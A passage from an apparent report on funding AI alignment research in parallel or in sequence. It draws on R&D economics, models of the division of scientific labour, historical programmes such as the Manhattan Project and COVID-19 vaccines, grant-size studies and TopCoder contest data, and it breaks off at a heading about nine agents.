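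The timing of projects also affects their expected cost. Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success over six periods, assuming that each project has a 5% chance of success and that spending stops after the first success. The best schedule was 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The numbers grow because later projects are needed only if all the earlier ones fail, so the largest batch goes last, when the funder is least likely to have to pay for it. The schedule contains 60 projects, but the funder pays for only 23 on average. With ten projects in every period, the average would be about 24, and Scherer noted that modest departures from the best schedule make little difference.

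Scherer also compared plans in which each test costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the tests must take place in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If the work can spread over four years and stop at the first success, the best plan allows up to 264 tests, which gives a 93% chance, though the average development time rises from one year to 1.9 years. Most of the extra profit comes from allowing a second year. These calculations assume that researchers learn nothing from failed tests. Scherer pointed out that if they do learn, there is more reason to work in sequence. There is more reason to work in parallel if simultaneous projects help one another, or if further successes are still useful after the first.

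A funder can use such a schedule only if each round is short compared with the time left. If a line of research takes eight years to show whether it works and the deadline is ten years away, there is time for only one round, so everything has to go into it.

### Which alignment research meets Nelson's conditions

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) considered parallel work most clearly justified when the technical advance is large, there is considerable uncertainty about which alternative is best, prototypes cost little compared with the whole system, and the early stages can substantially reduce the uncertainty.

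In the fighter example, a second prototype is worthwhile only when the early stage is cheap and informative. If a prototype costs more than $12 million, building a second one raises the total cost. If a prototype costs $10 million but flight tests identify a design's type correctly only 70% of the time, the Air Force gets a Type I design from two prototypes in 50% of cases instead of 64%, and the average cost is $95 million. A single prototype is then the best choice, even if each month of delay costs $1 million. The tests have to be right at least 76% of the time for a second prototype to be worthwhile.

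The evidence for the uncertainty is stronger than the evidence for the value of early tests. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies of military projects and a few civilian ones. Of six fighters he described, four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. Nobody could have picked the best fighter from paper designs with much confidence. Klein added that the timing of learning matters. If a $100 million project yields nothing useful until the end, the only way to improve on the initial estimate is to spend the $100 million.

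Alignment easily meets the conditions about large advances and uncertainty, since the field has no agreed method. Whether early work is cheap and informative depends on the kind of research. A small team can test debate, or a technique for reading a model's internal workings, on an existing model within months. This costs far less than building the method into an AI company's most advanced system. The experiment shows whether the method works on that model but is weaker evidence about more capable ones. This research fits Nelson's example fairly well, and a funder could reasonably start many such projects and drop most of them.

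Theoretical research such as agent foundations is also cheap, since it needs little beyond salaries, but it produces no early prototype to test. If Soares is right that good concepts emerge only after researchers have spent years reworking the ideas, a funder may learn almost nothing about a line's prospects until late, as in Klein's bad case. A funder can still reasonably run several such lines as insurance, just as the United States took four methods of making fissile material into production for the atomic bomb. But the funder then pays for every line in full, without the savings that made two prototypes cheaper than one. Nelson's argument therefore works best for the research that Soares already thought many people could do at once, and worst for the slow conceptual work that the parallel strategy is meant to support.

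### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

In Nelson's example, the Air Force decides how many designs to try, but scientists mostly choose their own topics and may all choose the same one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this problem with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) describes chemists who are trying to find a molecule's structure and can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays offer the better chance, so each chemist sensibly uses them. But only model-building would have worked, so the community never finds the structure. It would have done better if some chemists had used the method they all considered inferior.

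Kitcher supposed that when n people use a method, their chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance with unlimited labour and k is how quickly extra people help. The first few people add a lot, and later ones add less and less. He assumed for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can work. If p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p and there are N chemists, the best number to put on the more promising method is

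(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 100 chemists, p₁ at 50%, p₂ at 25% and k at 0.1, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure if everyone uses X-rays. The best division is 53 or 54 people on X-rays and the rest on models, which raises the chance to almost 75%. Although X-rays are twice as promising, the split is nearly even because once 50 people are using them, another adds hardly anything. If the workforce is small enough, or the gap between the methods is large enough, everyone should use X-rays.

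Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded method is less attractive. These chemists settle into a division of 68 on X-rays and 32 on models, which gives their community a 74% chance of success, almost as high as the best possible division would give. Chemists who care only about using the better method would all use X-rays.

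This good outcome depends on how much the first few people working on a method can achieve. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. Suppose that each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and that the first few make slow progress. If all 100 chemists are using X-rays, someone who switches alone cuts their chance of the prize to about a sixth of what it was. Everyone therefore keeps using X-rays, even though there are enough people to give both methods a full trial. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who moves their whole group to the other method. With these numbers, a group of eight or more would gain by moving together.

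This is an argument for funding a new line with a team from the start. It also qualifies the proposal for a thousand small teams. If a line of alignment research needs 30 people to make progress, a thousand teams of four, each on a different line, would be too small to complete any of them.

The model makes two assumptions that may not hold for alignment: everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds it, and researchers roughly know each method's chances. Kitcher defended the second as an idealisation of the kind philosophers commonly make when discussing how well evidence supports a theory, since scientists do have a rough sense of when a method is too crowded or has poor prospects. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg instead represents research approaches as points on a landscape that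 scientists do not know at the start and have to explore. That seems closer to alignment, where people disagree about whether the main approaches can work at all.

### Prizes for being first

Under the priority rule in science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, even if others were about to make it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this rule helps distribute researchers efficiently among research programmes. It works especially well when a second success adds little to the first, since society then has no reason to reward the second.

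This is the case in which one solution to alignment is enough. In the other cases, rewarding only the first success would discourage useful work. Strevens later studied how the rule can fail in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which gives several reasons why one programme may attract far more researchers than it should.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, also objected that Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments assume published findings can be replicated, even though the priority rule gives researchers little reason to try. In alignment, where a proposed solution may look right but be wrong, paying people to check others' results may be worth as much as funding another line of research.

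Economists are also less confident that competition for a prize produces the right mix of projects. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) found that when the winner receives the whole value of a discovery and competitors do not mind risk, markets produce too many discoveries, too much variation in their quality, and too many duplicates.

A small example, invented for this report, shows why competitors may choose projects that are too similar. Approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B has a 20% chance, independently of each other. Anyone who pursues an approach that works will solve the problem. The first to solve it takes the prize, and everyone who solves it is equally likely to be first. If two researchers both choose A, each has a 25% chance of the prize. If one of them moves to B, that researcher's chance falls to 15%. Both therefore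 stay on A, and the chance of a solution is 50% instead of the 60% it would be if they divided the work. The second researcher on A doesn't make a solution more likely, but has a 25% chance of taking a prize that would otherwise have gone to the first. Kitcher's hundred chemists avoid this problem because crowding makes the popular method less attractive. The problem is worst when there are few competitors and one approach looks much better than the rest, and few people have done serious alignment research for most of the field's history.

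Other economic models give different answers. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that neither firms nor society prefer correlated projects as such. In the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* explains that some duplication is justified under uncertainty because it raises the chance of success, although competition can produce too much of it.

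None of these models settles whether alignment researchers will diversify, because the result depends on what they are competing for. They compete more often for jobs, grants or reputation than for patents, and they may get these long before anyone knows whether their approach works. If funders give grants to people whose ideas resemble their own, newcomers will crowd into familiar lines, much as one reader of Soares's essay feared. Crowding need not deter them, since their rewards don't depend on finding the solution first, so a funder who wants variety has to pay for it deliberately.

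### When everyone learns of a failure at once

Researchers who start out on different lines of research may still abandon some of them too early. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The stain used in the study does not show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

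The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to introduce a set of simulations in 2010, building on simpler ones from 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes both versions and tests how far the results hold. In the simpler version, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works slightly more often, but at first they do not know whether the new drug is better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently prefer to 1,000 patients. The doctors then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They do this by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

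Doctors learn nothing new by giving the old drug, because they already know how well it works. If misleading results persuade every doctor that the new drug is worse, they all stop using it and nobody can discover the mistake. Such results are common in Zollman's model, where the new drug works 50.1% of the time and looks worse than the old one in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients.

Zollman compared a complete network, in which every doctor sees all the results, with a ring, in which each doctor sees only those of two neighbours. The complete network reached agreement faster, but the ring was more likely to agree on the better drug. Unlucky results in one part of the ring did not reach everybody at once, so somebody usually kept using the new drug long enough to show its advantage. The 2010 version let the doctors consider any success rate for either drug and ran for 10,000 rounds, and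 the ring still did better.

He also found that starting people with strong opinions kept them from giving up too soon. When opinions were very strong, the complete network did best, because doctors held on to their views long enough to test them and then had plenty of evidence to change their minds. But when doctors had very strong opinions and also saw few of their colleagues' results, many groups had still not agreed by the end. So a community needs variety for a while, but must then be able to abandon the lines that do not work.

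Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simpler simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. They found that the ring does better only on hard problems, where there are few researchers, each round brings little data and the two options are nearly equal. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished when the drug worked at least 52.5% of the time. At 52.5%, the new drug looks worse in only about one in twenty batches of 1,000 patients, and doctors who pool ten batches will almost never be misled.

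Larger groups also gained less reliability from the ring and lost much more time. With 100 doctors and a new drug that worked 50.1% of the time, the ring always reached the right answer, and the complete network did so 99.1% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. For anyone with a deadline, gaining less than one percentage point of reliability doesn't justify waiting about a hundred times as long.

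Alignment shares some of the features that make learning hard in these simulations. Few people work on any particular line, and a line may produce only a handful of informative results a year. It is less clear that competing lines are nearly equal in promise. The model also has no equivalent of a long theoretical project. Its doctors get a usable result in every round and can always return to a drug they dropped, whereas a research group that loses its funding may break up for good. Abandoning a line early is therefore more harmful in alignment than in the simulations, even if it happens no more often.

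Having researchers share less is a poor remedy because, as Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out, it deprives them of data when data are already scarce. They preferred stubborn or exploratory researchers, who keep investigating options that look less promising, and higher standards of evidence for accepting or rejecting a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* finds that many known ways to improve group decisions work the same way, by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer while the group looks for agreement.

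In another model that Rosenstock and colleagues examined, eight researchers usually chose whichever option had the best results so far but sometimes tried the other one. When they tried the other option 5% of the time, the ring performed better, but when they did so 35% of the time, the complete network did. As in the drug simulations, the difference between the networks shrank when the better option was easier to recognise. A funder can create this kind of exploration directly by giving a few out-of-favour lines several years of secure funding while everyone continues to publish their results.

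## What past research programmes and funding records show

Governments have sometimes paid for several approaches to one goal at once, including some that looked less promising. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It employed 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*.

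### The atomic bomb

An atomic bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, either of which can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing one or the other, and expected each to cost about $100 million.

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes James Conant, one of the project's leaders, who argued that month for keeping all five. Conant wrote that they looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped some of them at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

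He was right that early rankings were unreliable. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and the centrifuge. Engineers could not get the centrifuge to work well enough, and in November 1942 officials cancelled its production plant. The method was sound, and poorer countries later preferred it for enriching uranium, but it would have taken too long.

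Scherer counts four approaches that went into production: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and plutonium reactors. Thermal diffusion uses a temperature difference to separate uranium. The project's leaders rejected it at the start and took it up only in 1944, when the other approaches were in trouble.

The Manhattan Project worked on more than one bomb design. The first choice was a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

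By the middle of 1944, the Manhattan Project's plan for building an atomic bomb had nearly failed. In April, the first plutonium made in a reactor had reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. In the gun design, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another, the reaction would start too soon and the bomb would explode only weakly. The design would therefore work only with uranium, and none of the project's enrichment methods had produced uranium that was rich enough.

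Two changes rescued the Manhattan Project. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. He had also suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before another plant took over. A physicist had been studying that method separately for the Navy, and a contractor got 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental equipment. In 1945 uranium passed through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium bomb.

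The project succeeded partly because three competing methods turned out to be useful as stages of one process, not because it picked a single winner, as Nelson's fighter example might suggest. The methods could be combined because all three produced uranium-235, at different levels of enrichment. Lines of alignment research seldom have a common product like this.

The project also had leaders who could see all the work and move staff between parts of it. When Oppenheimer wound down the plutonium gun, he arranged to keep the necessary people and equipment so that work could resume within a month if the new measurements proved wrong. A foundation that gives grants to independent researchers has much less power to move people between projects or keep them available.

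All the Manhattan Project's approaches shared one assumption, that a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi's team confirmed this in December 1942, a few months after the project began, which removed the main risk that all the approaches would fail together. The other big decisions also rested on physical measurements, such as how enriched the uranium was or how often plutonium atoms split. In July 1945 the scientists tested the implosion design by exploding a bomb in the desert.

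Money hardly constrained the Manhattan Project, but time did. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb needed. They answered that they might be wrong by a factor of ten. To save time, the project skipped pilot plants and designed factories while research was still under way. Gillier and Lenfle found in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the implosion experiments lacked theory, suitable instruments and established organisations to run them.

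### COVID-19 vaccines

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. It considered four vaccine platforms, which are general methods of provoking an immune response. Bloomberg's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* reported eight candidates. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes six candidates that the government had publicly backed, two on each of three platforms.

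| Platform | Candidates | Position in the US at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA, which instructs cells to make a viral protein | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both authorised for emergency use |
| Harmless virus that carries the gene for the protein | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Both in final-stage trials |
| The protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the response | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in final-stage trials, Sanofi/GSK not yet |

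The first two vaccines used mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Of the three platforms, only protein had a record of licensed vaccines, and it was the slowest. American regulators authorised Janssen's vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorised the programme's remaining two. If the government had backed only the protein platform, Americans would have waited about a year and a half longer for a vaccine from the programme.

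Other candidates failed outright. *Counting on COVID-19 Vaccine* recounts that Merck dropped two vaccines after early trials because they produced weaker immune responses than their competitors. Both used live viruses that can still multiply, the fourth platform Warp Speed had considered, so spreading money across platforms protected against the failure of one. Imperial College London abandoned a vaccine based on self-amplifying RNA. *SARS-CoV-2*, a review that lists about 13 abandoned candidates, adds that Sanofi gave up an mRNA vaccine because the Pfizer and Moderna ones had become widely available. A count of failures can therefore include projects that stopped only because others had succeeded.

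All six candidates taught the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. If antibodies against the spike had given no protection, all six would probably have failed. The antibodies did protect people, so most of the candidates worked. American or European regulators eventually approved all six, though approval for the Sanofi/GSK vaccine came only in November 2022, for a version based on a later variant.

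Far more vaccine candidates succeeded than past experience would suggest if they had been independent. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, about a third of infectious-disease vaccine candidates that enter trials reach the public. At that rate, six independent candidates would all succeed about once in 700 attempts. One explanation is that the candidates shared a target. Another is that officials chose strong companies and gave them money that most developers never get.

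The programme was very fast. Critics objected that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years, the trade publication BioCentury reported. But researchers had completed much of the serial work before 2020. Janssen had already used its platform for an Ebola vaccine. Researchers had been experimenting with using mRNA to make proteins in the body since about 1990, and had studied the spike proteins of two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. This work allowed scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health to settle the design of their vaccine two days after China released the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

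Companies saved more time by overlapping trial phases and starting large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Trials with tens of thousands of people then showed that the first two vaccines were about 95% effective. After that, manufacturing limited how fast companies could release doses. They had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021, and GAO found shortages of plants, trained staff and materials. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within one week.

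For alignment, the vaccine programme mostly shows what parallel funding can do once the basic concepts exist, and it provides little evidence about how to develop those concepts quickly.

### Synthetic penicillin

The Allies also pursued penicillin in two ways during the Second World War, growing it from mould while trying to synthesise it from simpler chemicals. According to Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, they attempted synthesis because mould produced very little penicillin, the product was expensive and often contaminated, and chemists on both sides of the Atlantic thought they could synthesise the drug fairly soon.

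Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, lists nine American companies and two universities that worked on synthesizing penicillin under government contracts. British laboratories also took part. Uncertainty about the molecule's structure hindered them all. In late 1943 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that it contained an unusual ring of four atoms, but chemists at Merck could not confirm this. The British and American moulds also turned out to make slightly different penicillins. X-ray studies at Oxford settled the structure in 1945.

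When the US government withdrew its support at the end of 1945, nobody had found a practical way to synthesise penicillin. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed the first full synthesis only in 1957. Chemists of the 1940s had no gentle way to close the molecule's fragile ring. Sheehan closed it with a reagent that he had helped introduce for similar bonds in 1955. Hundreds of chemists working at once had failed without such a method, and the synthesis succeeded only after someone had spent years developing one. Of the cases here, this is the closest to what Soares fears for alignment.

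Efforts to produce penicillin by fermentation, meanwhile, succeeded. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough penicillin for about 100 patients. By early 1945 monthly output was 40 to 50 times what it had been at the start of the programme, and the Allies had adequate stocks. The decisive step was growing the mould throughout a tank of liquid instead of only on the surface.

The penicillin programme reached its goal because it pursued fermentation as well as chemical synthesis, which failed completely. Adding a twelfth organisation to the American synthesis effort would probably have made little difference. Fermentation also had a long history. Pfizer had been making citric acid in deep tanks since 1923, using research from about 1917. Bud (2011) argues that accounts celebrating British science and American technology have overlooked the earlier network of people who developed this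 kind of fermentation.

### HIV vaccines

HIV is a much longer story of failure. Scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s, and developers have since run hundreds of clinical trials of possible vaccines. Only a few vaccines have reached trials large enough to show whether they prevent infection. The main ones, as Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines*, summarise them, are these:

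| Trial | Years | Intended immune response | Estimated reduction in infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | 1998–2003 | Antibodies | 6%, consistent with no effect |
| VAX003 | 1998–2003 | Antibodies | None |
| STEP | 2004–2007 | T cells, which attack infected cells | None, and more infections in some men |
| Phambili | 2007 | T cells | None, stopped early because of STEP |
| RV144 | 2003–2009 | Antibodies and T cells | 31% |
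| HVTN 505 | 2009–2013 | Mainly T cells | None |
| HVTN 702 | 2016–2020 | Antibodies and T cells | None |
| Imbokodo | 2017–2021 | Both, against many strains | 14%, consistent with no effect |
| Mosaico | 2019–2023 | Both, against many strains | None |

In these trials, researchers first tried to produce antibodies, then T-cell responses, then both. All three strategies ran into the same problem of HIV's variability, which is up to 15% within a subtype and up to 40% between subtypes, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. The immune system also tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which vary most. Antibodies against these parts therefore work on few other strains, as aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains.

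Another pair of trials gives good evidence that strain diversity was to blame. Researchers gave people infusions of an antibody called VRC01 instead of a vaccine. It prevented about 75% of infections with strains that were sensitive to it, but only about 30% of circulating strains were, and the treatment did not significantly reduce infections overall.

Developers tried to build on RV144, the only trial with even modest success, by adapting its vaccine to the strains common in southern Africa. The new version did well in early trials but gave no protection in HVTN 702. The Imbokodo and Mosaico vaccines also looked promising. *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads* reports that a version protected 67% of macaques from a related virus. More than 99% of the people who received Mosaico's vaccine produced antibodies that bound to the viral protein. These early results were easy to measure but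 did not predict protection in people, so a funder who had used them to choose among vaccines would have chosen badly.

The nine trials were spread over 25 years, and one theory of immunity dominated for much of that time, so they were not nine simultaneous bets. If more researchers had worked from the start on vaccines that produce broadly effective antibodies, the field might have turned to them sooner, but it would still have needed tools that took decades to develop. Most of the trials lasted between three and six years, which limited how quickly anyone could use the results. Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away while researchers work on this newer kind of vaccine, which would put it nearly half a century after the discovery of the virus.

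### Drugs for Alzheimer's disease

It is harder to say whether Alzheimer's drugs failed for one shared reason. For thirty years, the leading theory has been that a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain and sets off the damage. Many companies therefore tried to block or remove amyloid. They used different molecules, but all the drugs would fail if blocking or removing it did not help patients.

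*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* cites an analysis of 244 Alzheimer's compounds tested between 2002 and 2012, of which one won approval. A later analysis of disease-modifying drugs from 2003 onwards found two successes and 98 failures. At a 2% success rate, a funder would need about 114 independent candidates for a 90% chance of at least one success. At a rate of one in 244, the funder would need about 560.

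Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid have had mixed results. *From Better Diagnostics to Earlier Treatment* describes two large trials in which the antibody gantenerumab removed amyloid plaque without clearly benefiting patients. In a trial of another antibody, lecanemab, patients who took the drug declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those who took a placebo, according to *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer's Disease*. US regulators gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024, though neither stops the disease.

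*Use of anti-amyloid therapies for Alzheimer's disease in Brazil* gives two explanations for the earlier failures. The amyloid theory may be wrong or incomplete, or the trials may have been badly designed, for instance by enrolling patients who were unlikely to respond. The modest success of lecanemab fits both explanations, since removing amyloid should help a little if the theory is only partly right, and choosing patients more carefully should help if companies had been treating the wrong ones.

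Alzheimer's drugs aimed at targets other than amyloid have failed too, so the focus on amyloid cannot fully explain the failures. Companies with very different theories relied on animals that do not develop the human disease, and many treated people whose brains were already badly damaged. Diversifying only across drug targets would not have removed these shared weaknesses.

The Alzheimer's record also shows that a count of successes can be uncertain. One of the two successes in the later analysis was aducanumab, which American regulators approved in 2021 on disputed evidence and its maker discontinued in 2024. Excluding it would halve that analysis's success rate.

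### Which cases people remember

The atomic bomb and COVID-19 vaccines are much easier to find as examples of parallel research than the attempt to synthesise penicillin. Swann observed in 1983 that almost all of the many histories of penicillin neglected the synthesis programme. If 100 programmes each had a 10% chance of success and historians wrote only about those that succeeded, a reader would find about ten cases, all successful, and could easily conclude that the strategy nearly always works.

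Scherer acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how often people use parallel approaches, though he thinks the famous cases are fairly typical. His other examples were also successes. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for light-bulb filaments. DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five further. A drug company examined 367 molecules before it found a good candidate for preventing transplant rejection. In all three cases, each trial was cheap and the result was soon clear, so they are more like testing many small techniques on an existing AI model than like a 30-year line of research.

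The vaccine and Alzheimer's success rates are less biased because they include failures. The rate is about one in three for vaccines and less than one in a hundred for Alzheimer's. To estimate the chance of success in alignment from this history, a funder would first have to decide which of the two problems alignment resembles. Half a dozen lines of research may be enough if it resembles vaccines, but even a hundred may be too few if it resembles Alzheimer's.

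Historians cannot rerun a programme with fewer approaches. The Manhattan Project used several methods and succeeded, but nobody knows how much later the bomb would have come if its leaders had put all the money into two of them. In all of the successful cases, governments also removed most limits on money, companies shared information they would normally keep secret, and many of the best people in the field worked on the problem.

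Success was also relatively easy to recognise. A test detonation shows whether a bomb works, and a large enough trial shows how many infections a vaccine prevents. But before those trials, HIV vaccine developers had to rely on tests that misled them. Alignment researchers may lack even a decisive final test.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

Funding records avoid some of these problems because they cover ordinary researchers as well as famous projects. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures over four years: number of papers, citations to those papers, citations to the most-cited paper and number of highly cited papers.

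Fortin and Currie found that researchers with more money did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak, and those with large grants generally had less impact per dollar. Researchers whose grants grew did not predictably achieve more. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders would probably do better to support a diverse group of researchers than to concentrate money on an elite.

When funding has diminishing returns, splitting a grant can greatly increase total output. Suppose a researcher's output grows with the square root of funding. If a funder splits one grant of $400,000 into four of $100,000, each recipient produces half as much as the single one would have, so together they produce twice as much. This assumes the other three recipients are as capable as the first. In practice, a funder who gives more grants has to fund lower-ranked applicants, although the weak relationship in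 the Canadian data suggests that the ranking may not be a very good guide to capability.

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the studies with data also found that performance levelled off, or grew more slowly than funding, as grants became larger. These results matter more than the count of arguments, which mainly shows what people who write about research funding tend to think.

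In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied researchers with grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science since 1991. Because citations are an imperfect measure of new ideas, they counted how often each researcher's papers contained keywords associated with emerging topics, before and after the grant. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords, but grants of less than 5 million yen a year, then worth roughly $35,000, produced the most per yen. Grant types that gave small amounts to a wide range of people, including those without outstanding records, also did well for their cost.

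Small grants to people without an established reputation are not obviously a waste of money, which is the most useful result here for someone funding alignment research. It supports giving newcomers a chance to try their own ideas. But none of the three works compares a field that pursued many approaches with one that pursued few. The number of grants is not a reliable measure of the number of approaches, because fifty small grants can all fund work on the same idea, while one large laboratory can pursue five different lines of research.

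The results are also observational. Researchers who receive large grants differ from others in seniority, field and the cost of their experiments. Someone who needs expensive equipment may publish less per dollar than a theorist without being a worse investment. A four-year period is too short to capture work that takes a decade to produce results, which is the kind of work the serial argument is about.

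Papers, citations and new keywords also add up across researchers in a way that progress towards one hard goal may not. A hundred grants can produce a hundred useful papers without solving the problem they were all meant to address. Some goals, like the methods in Kitcher's second example, also need a critical mass of money or people. Averages from ordinary university grants would have done very little to help Groves decide whether to split the budget for a gaseous diffusion plant.

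## Experiments with parallel researchers, human and automated

Grant records can't show what would have happened if more people had worked on a problem. Software contests give better evidence, because many groups attempt the same problem at the same time and a computer scores every answer.

### Software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. Entrants in its regular contests had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and faster correct solutions earned more points. TopCoder assigned entrants to virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room in a division got the same problems, but entrants competed mainly within their own room.

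Rooms differed in size for reasons unrelated to the problems. The number of entrants did not always divide evenly into rooms of 20, and some people who signed up never appeared. Boudreau and his co-authors could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem, adjusting for each person's skill rating. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations from the stronger of TopCoder's two divisions between 2001 and 2007.

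Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about five points, from a typical average of 283. Many economists had predicted a fall, because people with more rivals are less likely to win and so have less reason to try hard. Some models put the ideal number of entrants at two. But the best score in the room fell by only about one point per extra competitor, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Individuals did slightly worse, but a larger group was more likely to produce an exceptional solution, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

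Adding entrants can raise the chance of an outstanding solution, but the extra rivalry can cancel that gain by lowering each entrant's chance. If each of 15 entrants independently has a 10% chance of an outstanding solution, the chance of getting at least one is 79%. With 20 entrants and the same individual chance, it rises to 88%. If the extra rivalry cuts each entrant's chance to 7.6%, it falls back to 79%.

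The balance depended on how uncertain the problem was. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with one or more of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory. About half the problems had a single label, and programmers could usually solve these with a standard method. Problems that combined several areas tended to need a new approach. In a single-area problem about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table, 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Of the 338 people who opened a basketball problem that combined three areas, 47 solved it.

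| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in best score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Extra competitors made the best solution worse on single-area problems and slightly better on the others. The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but the standard errors suggest that the 2.2-point gain could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that organisers should let everyone enter only when a problem is highly uncertain, as alignment is.

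Unlike alignment research, the contests lasted just over an hour and had answers a computer could check. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the data provide little evidence about going from one researcher to ten. The loss of effort also came from rivalry, which a funder can partly avoid by paying people to pursue different lines instead of offering a prize. Removing the prize money alone may not be enough, because average scores fell just as much in contests that had none. Competitors in those contests may still have cared about TopCoder's public rankings, which some employers used in hiring.

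*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects errors in an earlier theory and shows that some highly skilled entrants may try harder when they face more rivals. The TopCoder results don't clearly show this effect. Each extra competitor lowered the 90th-percentile score by about nine points and the median score by less than two, though the difference may partly reflect the fact that scores can't fall below zero.

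### Nine agents and one alignment problem

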